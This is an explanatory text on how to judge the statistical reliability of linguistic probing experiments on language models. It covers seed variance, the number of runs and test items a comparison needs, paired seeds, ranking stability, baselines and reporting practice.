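Holmes is a benchmark made up entirely of probing tasks. Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained linear probes for 208 English datasets on the last layer of 59 language models. The datasets include constituent and dependency labelling, but neither kind of parsing. Besides the probe's score, the researchers report three checks:

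- **Deviation** is the standard deviation over five seeds. It averaged 0.02 on a scale where 1 is a perfect score.
- **Compression** is the uniform codelength divided by the measured codelength. It averaged 1.9, so the labels took about half as many bits as they would without a probe.
- **Selectivity** compares the real task with a control task. It averaged 0.31, measured only on models with up to 200 million parameters to save computation.

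They also compute each dataset's discriminability, which is the Kendall's τ between its ranking of the models and the overall ranking.

These checks are more thorough than those in most probing studies, but they leave some gaps. A deviation of 0.02, or 2 points, is too large to detect a one-point difference on a single dataset with five seeds. The average also doesn't show how much the constituent and dependency datasets varied. Waldis and colleagues interpret a lower deviation as a sign of better encoding, but a probe that always predicts the most frequent label has a deviation of zero. They cite the correlation between score and selectivity (τ = 0.65) as evidence that the scores are reliable, but part of this correlation is automatic because selectivity is the score minus another number.

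### Six criteria

The table adds criteria for the ceiling, the test set and the choice of probe. Most of the measures come from published work, but the list as a whole is a synthesis and not an established standard.

| Criterion | Measure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Small spread | Standard deviation between runs, relative to the difference of interest | Standard power analysis |
| Stable ranking | Kendall's τ between the rankings from different seeds | Synthesis, using a standard measure |
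| Separation from baselines | Gap between real and baseline scores over repeated runs | Hewitt and Liang; Li and Kim |
| Room below the ceiling | Best attainable score minus current score | Synthesis |
| Enough test items | Probability of detecting the difference on a test set of that size | Zhu and colleagues |
| Agreement | Correlation between rankings from different probes or datasets | Eger and colleagues for probes, Holmes for datasets |

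### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares two encoders whose true scores differ by $d$ points, and each score has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. With $n$ runs per encoder, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To pass this threshold in 80% of studies, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for $n$ gives

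$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{d^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs needed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives run counts that match this formula for AI agents that fix software bugs. The agents' success rates had a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, so detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent.

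The table shows how many runs per model are needed to detect a one-point difference. The last column gives the number for a t-test.

| Standard deviation | Example | Formula | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Average Holmes dataset | 63 | 64 |
| 1.5 | Median coding agent | 36 | 37 |
| 0.5 | Zhou and colleagues' constituent labelling, if ±0.25 is a variance | 4 | 6 |
| 0.35 | Largest deviation for DepProbe's heads | 2 | 4 |

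The formula underestimates how many runs are needed when that number is small, because it treats $s$ as known. Researchers estimate $s$ from the same few runs, and a t-test allows for this by raising the threshold. With two runs per encoder, the difference must exceed 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. If $s$ is 0.35, two runs per encoder detect a one-point difference only 36% of the time, instead of the intended 80%. Three runs raise this to about 75% and four to 92%. With 36 runs per encoder, the threshold is 1.99, so the correction hardly matters. Some entries in Bjarnason and colleagues' table come from a single run, which provides no estimate of the spread.

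A small pilot study can also lead researchers to plan too few runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a study of reinforcement learning, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out that a standard deviation estimated from five runs can easily be 40% too low. In their example, a researcher with such an estimate would plan seven runs when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculated number.

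For a small probe on stored vectors, 20 runs are usually practical. Even with 20 runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. The formula squares $s$, so the required number of runs could be from 0.6 to 2.1 times the planned number.

Colas and colleagues also warn against using a bootstrap with few runs. When they compared groups of runs from a single algorithm, a bootstrap test with fewer than ten runs per group found a difference about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate.

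More runs on the same pretrained encoder do not reduce the variance due to the pretraining seed.

### Pairing runs

A researcher comparing two encoders can often use fewer runs by giving both the same seeds and analysing the difference for each seed. Suppose one encoder scores 84.0, 86.0 and 85.0 on three seeds, and the other scores 83.1, 84.9 and 84.0 on the same seeds. Each encoder's scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, but the differences are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

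If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two encoders' scores across seeds, the number of pairs needed is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} \approx 7.85\,\frac{s_D^2}{d^2} = 15.7\,(1-\rho)\,\frac{s^2}{d^2}$$

Here $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. If $s$ is 1.5 and $\rho$ is 0.5, detecting a one-point difference takes 18 pairs instead of 36 separate runs per encoder. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends estimating $s_D$ directly, for example from a pilot with ten seeds.

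Pairing helps only if a seed affects both encoders in a similar way, which may not happen for a probe with hidden layers. Jordan's results show that a tiny change early in training can lead to an unrelated outcome, and two encoders give the probe entirely different vectors from the start. Pairing is more promising if each seed also selects the training or test sentences, because an unusually hard sample should lower both encoders' scores.

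If the paired runs are uncorrelated, pairing makes the test slightly weaker. With four runs per encoder, the significance threshold is 2.45 standard errors for separate runs but 3.18 for pairs. The pilot study should therefore estimate the correlation before the researcher relies on it.

### Rankings across seeds

The same two quantities, $s$ and $d$, determine how often a single run of each encoder puts them in the right order. For normally distributed scores, the probability is

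$$P(\text{correct order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true difference of one point, this probability is 98% if $s$ is 0.35, but only 68% if $s$ is 1.5. Averaging five runs per encoder raises the 68% to 85%.

To compare a larger set of models or layers, a researcher can rank them separately for each seed and average Kendall's τ over all pairs of seeds. In Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment, layer 1 of ELMo came first with one seed and layer 2 with another, while layer 0 was far behind. The two seeds agree on two of the three pairs of layers, so τ is 0.33. It is this low only because two layers with nearly equal results changed places, so it helps to report which pairs switched order as well as the average.

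*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses a similar idea, called decision accuracy, to choose how many seeds it needs to tell pairs of models apart. It also calculates the fraction of pairs that can be distinguished with a given number of seeds.

Rankings that combine many tasks can remain fairly stable when the training data is greatly reduced. Waldis and colleagues built a reduced version of Holmes that uses 1/32 of the training examples and about 3% of the computation. With 95% confidence, a model's overall rank changes by no more than about 1.5 places. This limit is 0.9 places with half the examples and 2.6 with 1/512 of them. A ranking based on one syntactic task would probably be less stable, since it has no other datasets to average over.

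### Testing a probe against a null distribution

A probe's scores should be clearly higher than those of a baseline, and the baseline varies between runs too. Li and Kim therefore compare two distributions. For each test of grammaticality, they fit their probe 100 times, each time on a new random sample of usually 1,600 sentences. They then repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to obtain a null distribution. A probe succeeds if it meets two conditions:

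1. Its average accuracy is significantly higher than the null average in Welch's t-test, which allows the two distributions to have different variances. The researchers correct the p-values for the number of tests.
2. Its average accuracy exceeds the null average by at least 5%.

The second condition is necessary because 100 runs can make a trivial difference statistically significant. By the formula above, 100 runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The t-test also overstates significance because the runs share data. When the researchers draw 1,600 sentences from a dataset of 2,000, any two samples share about 80% of their sentences.

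Li and Kim based the 5% threshold on a control. In "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", the grammatical difference appears only at the verb. A probe on the word before the verb should not detect that difference. The control probes' results ranged from 2.6% below the null to 1.7% above it.

Shuffled labels are too weak a baseline for constituent or dependency labelling. Shuffling removes even the association between a word and its usual label, so almost any encoder would beat this baseline. Even an ELMo with random upper layers labels most dependencies correctly, so a syntactic probe should have to do better on the real encoder than on a random encoder or context-free vectors. The baseline should be run as many times as the real encoder. Measuring selectivity adds a check for memorisation.

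### Room below the ceiling

Scores near the ceiling vary little between runs, but they also differ little between models. The simplest measure of room for improvement is 100 minus the current score, which for BERT-large is 13.0 points on constituent labels and 4.6 on dependency labels. But the best attainable score may be well below 100, because annotators make mistakes and some sentences have more than one reasonable analysis.

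A fine-tuned model's score gives a rough idea of how well a probe could do. Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored only 1.8 points higher on constituents than the probe on frozen BERT-large, and 0.4 points higher on dependency labels, despite being a newer, better encoder trained for the task. A one-point difference on dependency labels would therefore be larger than the gap between these two models. Predicting heads leaves much more room for improvement, since DepProbe trails a full parser with the same type of encoder by 22.4 points.

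If a task has little room left, codelength may still separate the encoders.

### How many test items a comparison needs

More runs cannot make up for a small test set. Zhu and colleagues propose using a pilot study to estimate how much data is needed. They subsample the data, train both probes with several seeds, and repeatedly apply McNemar's test to samples of the test items. They measure power as the share of these tests that find a significant difference, and aim for at least 80%.

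The table shows three of their comparisons. GloVe is a set of word vectors that don't vary with context, and the corrupted BERT had been trained briefly on scrambled text. In the word-order task, the probe detects whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

| Comparison | Task | Difference in accuracy | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and corrupted BERT | Word order | 9 to 15 points | 256 were enough |
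| BERT and GloVe | Tense | 1 to 5 points | 1,024 were too few, 4,096 were enough |
| Logistic regression and a network, both on BERT | Word order | 1 to 2 points | 16,384 were too few |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last comparison as collapsed, meaning the two probes may not differ at all. A researcher who keeps adding data in such a case could spend a lot on annotation without finding a difference.

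They also propose a theoretical shortcut that avoids the simulations. If the pilot scores are $R_1$ and $R_2$, the recommended number of training examples is

$$N_{\text{train}} = \frac{8\,\ln(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{(R_1-R_2)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of possible probes and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For BERT and GloVe, this formula recommended between 158,000 and 4.6 million examples, depending on the pilot. In the simulations, about 16,000 training examples were enough.

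The paper also uses the wrong number of possible probes in its formula. A logistic regression on 768 numbers has 769 weights, and each can take $2^{32}$ values on a computer. The number of possible probes is therefore $(2^{32})^{769}$, but the paper uses $2^{32} \times 769$. Correcting this would make the recommendations more than 350 times larger, and so useless in practice. The simulations do not depend on this count, so the error does not affect their results.

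A simpler estimate follows from McNemar's test. If exactly one of the two probes is right on a share $q$ of the items, and their accuracies differ by $d$ (here as a fraction), then the number of independent test items needed for 80% power is roughly

$$n_{\text{items}} \approx 7.85\,\frac{q}{d^2}$$

Detecting a difference of 3.2 points with 20% disagreement takes about 1,500 items, which is consistent with the result for BERT and GloVe. Detecting a one-point difference with 5% disagreement takes about 3,900. A syntactic probe needs more items because errors within a sentence are correlated.

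McNemar's test requires both probes to label the same items, so it can compare two encoders on constituents but not a constituency score with a dependency score. Zhu and colleagues leave comparisons between tasks as an open problem.

### Agreement between samples, probes and datasets

Two probes can have similar scores even when they rely on different features of the vectors. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, tested this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They used 100 pairs of messages per language, each with one pleased and one annoyed message about the same topic. The direction from the average annoyed message to the average pleased one represents sentiment in the model.

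To test whether this direction is repeatable, they split 15 topics into two groups and computed a direction from each:

$$r = \hat{d}(S)^{T}\,\hat{d}(\bar{S})$$

$S$ and $\bar{S}$ are the two groups, and both directions have length 1, so $r$ is their cosine similarity. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged $r$ over 100 random splits. The table shows the range over four models, using the last token's vector.

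| Language | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 |

Logistic regression probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in all three languages. For the smallest Gemma 4 model on Yoruba, the probe was right 62.5% of the time, but the agreement was only 0.10. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that another set of topics gives an almost unrelated direction. Each half contained only about 30 pairs, so more data might have improved the agreement.

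High agreement can also be misleading. On another model, one layer had an agreement of 0.94 for Yoruba, but its direction was almost identical (similarity 0.997) to one that separates long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues exclude layers where the two directions are too similar.

Researchers could apply the same test to syntax by training one probe on each half of a treebank. For the structural probe, they should compare the product $B^TB$, which stays the same when $B$ is rotated.

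The choice of probe matters too, since Agarwal and colleagues' structural and head-word probes ranked the same models quite differently.

A useful test of a dataset is to train a probe on one grammatical phenomenon and evaluate it on another. Li and Kim did this with 40 of BLiMP's datasets, using the vector at the end of each sentence. Excluding tests within the same phenomenon lowered the share of successful probes by only 2.2 percentage points on average. By contrast, only 11% succeeded on properties such as plausibility and truth. The probes therefore generalised mostly to other grammatical phenomena, as a measure of grammaticality should.

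Averaging over datasets can also reduce the spread between seeds. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers are correct. A probe scores 1 for ranking the answers perfectly by reliability and 0 for ranking them at random. The table gives the standard deviation over five seeds for a probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

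| Training data | One test dataset | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Several other datasets | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Only other types of task | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If the seed affected each dataset independently and equally, averaging three datasets would divide the standard deviation by $\sqrt{3}$, reducing it from 0.10 to 0.06, which is close to the observed 0.05.

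The spread also grew as the training data became less like the test data. A seed test of a syntactic probe on ordinary sentences may therefore underestimate the spread on nonsense words or another type of text. A single seed can be especially misleading in such cases. A probe on the last layer, trained only on other types of task, scored −0.33 with one seed but averaged −0.02 over five.

An average over datasets can hide disagreement between them, so researchers should also report the individual scores. If two treebanks rank the encoders in opposite orders, their average could be very stable but have no clear meaning.

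### Applying the criteria to four tasks

The table applies the criteria to the two labelling and two parsing tasks. A dash means that none of the studies discussed so far provides evidence, though other studies may.

| Criterion | Constituent labelling | Constituency parsing | Dependency labelling | Dependency parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between probe seeds, in points | 0.25 or 0.5 (Zhou and colleagues) | — (two runs agreed at 96.3 F1) | Up to 0.13 (DepProbe, without given heads) | Up to 0.35 (DepProbe) |
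| Runs per encoder to detect one point | 3 to 6 | — | 2 | 4 |
| Stable ranking across probe seeds | — | — | — | — |
| Share of a random encoder's errors removed by pretraining | 39% (ELMo) | 36% in Basque, 48% in Chinese (mBERT) | 38% (ELMo) | 34% in Basque, 35% in Chinese (mBERT) |
| Room below the ceiling, in points | 1.8 to a fine-tuned model | 17.4 to a perfect score | 0.4 to a fine-tuned model | 22.4 to a full parser |
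| English test sentences | 12,217 | 2,416 | 2,075 | About 2,100 |
| Agreement between probe types | Error reduction of 39% or 25%, depending on the probe | Random vectors with a recurrent probe beat BERT with a single layer | Error reduction of 38% or 24%, depending on the probe | Rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 |
| Agreement between treebanks | — | Same order of four encoders in Basque and Chinese | — | Same order of four encoders in Basque and Chinese |

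Most rows combine results from different encoders, so small differences between columns mean little. The run counts are based on the t-test and account only for variation between probe seeds.

The two labelling tasks need few runs to detect a one-point difference, but good encoders may no longer differ by that much. Dependency labelling has the least room for improvement, so its small standard deviation is less of an advantage than it seems. Dependency parsing has a small measured spread and plenty of room for improvement. Its main weakness is that different types of probe give different results, so a researcher should use at least two.

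Researchers who train probes with several seeds on several encoders already have the scores needed to fill the empty row on rankings. They only need to publish those scores separately for each seed.

### What to report

A report of probe results should state:

- the encoder's exact checkpoint, the layer, and how the researchers chose that layer
- whether the task is labelling or parsing, with the treebank, label set, annotation scheme and treatment of punctuation
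- the type of probe, how it pools words, any penalty on its weights, and when training stops
- the number of runs, what changed between them, and the score of each run, including failed ones
- whether the spread is a range or a standard deviation, and whether the standard deviation divides by the number of runs or by one less
- the baseline scores, with the same number of runs
- the number of test sentences and test items
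- the smallest difference the study was designed to detect, and a confidence interval for the difference it found.

With invented numbers, the central result could read: "Over ten paired probe seeds, UUAS averaged 82.4 at layer 15 and 81.7 at layer 16. The mean difference was 0.7 points, with a sample standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and a 95% interval of 0.4 to 1.0. When we also resampled the test sentences, the interval widened to 0.1 to 1.3. All runs used one pretrained checkpoint."
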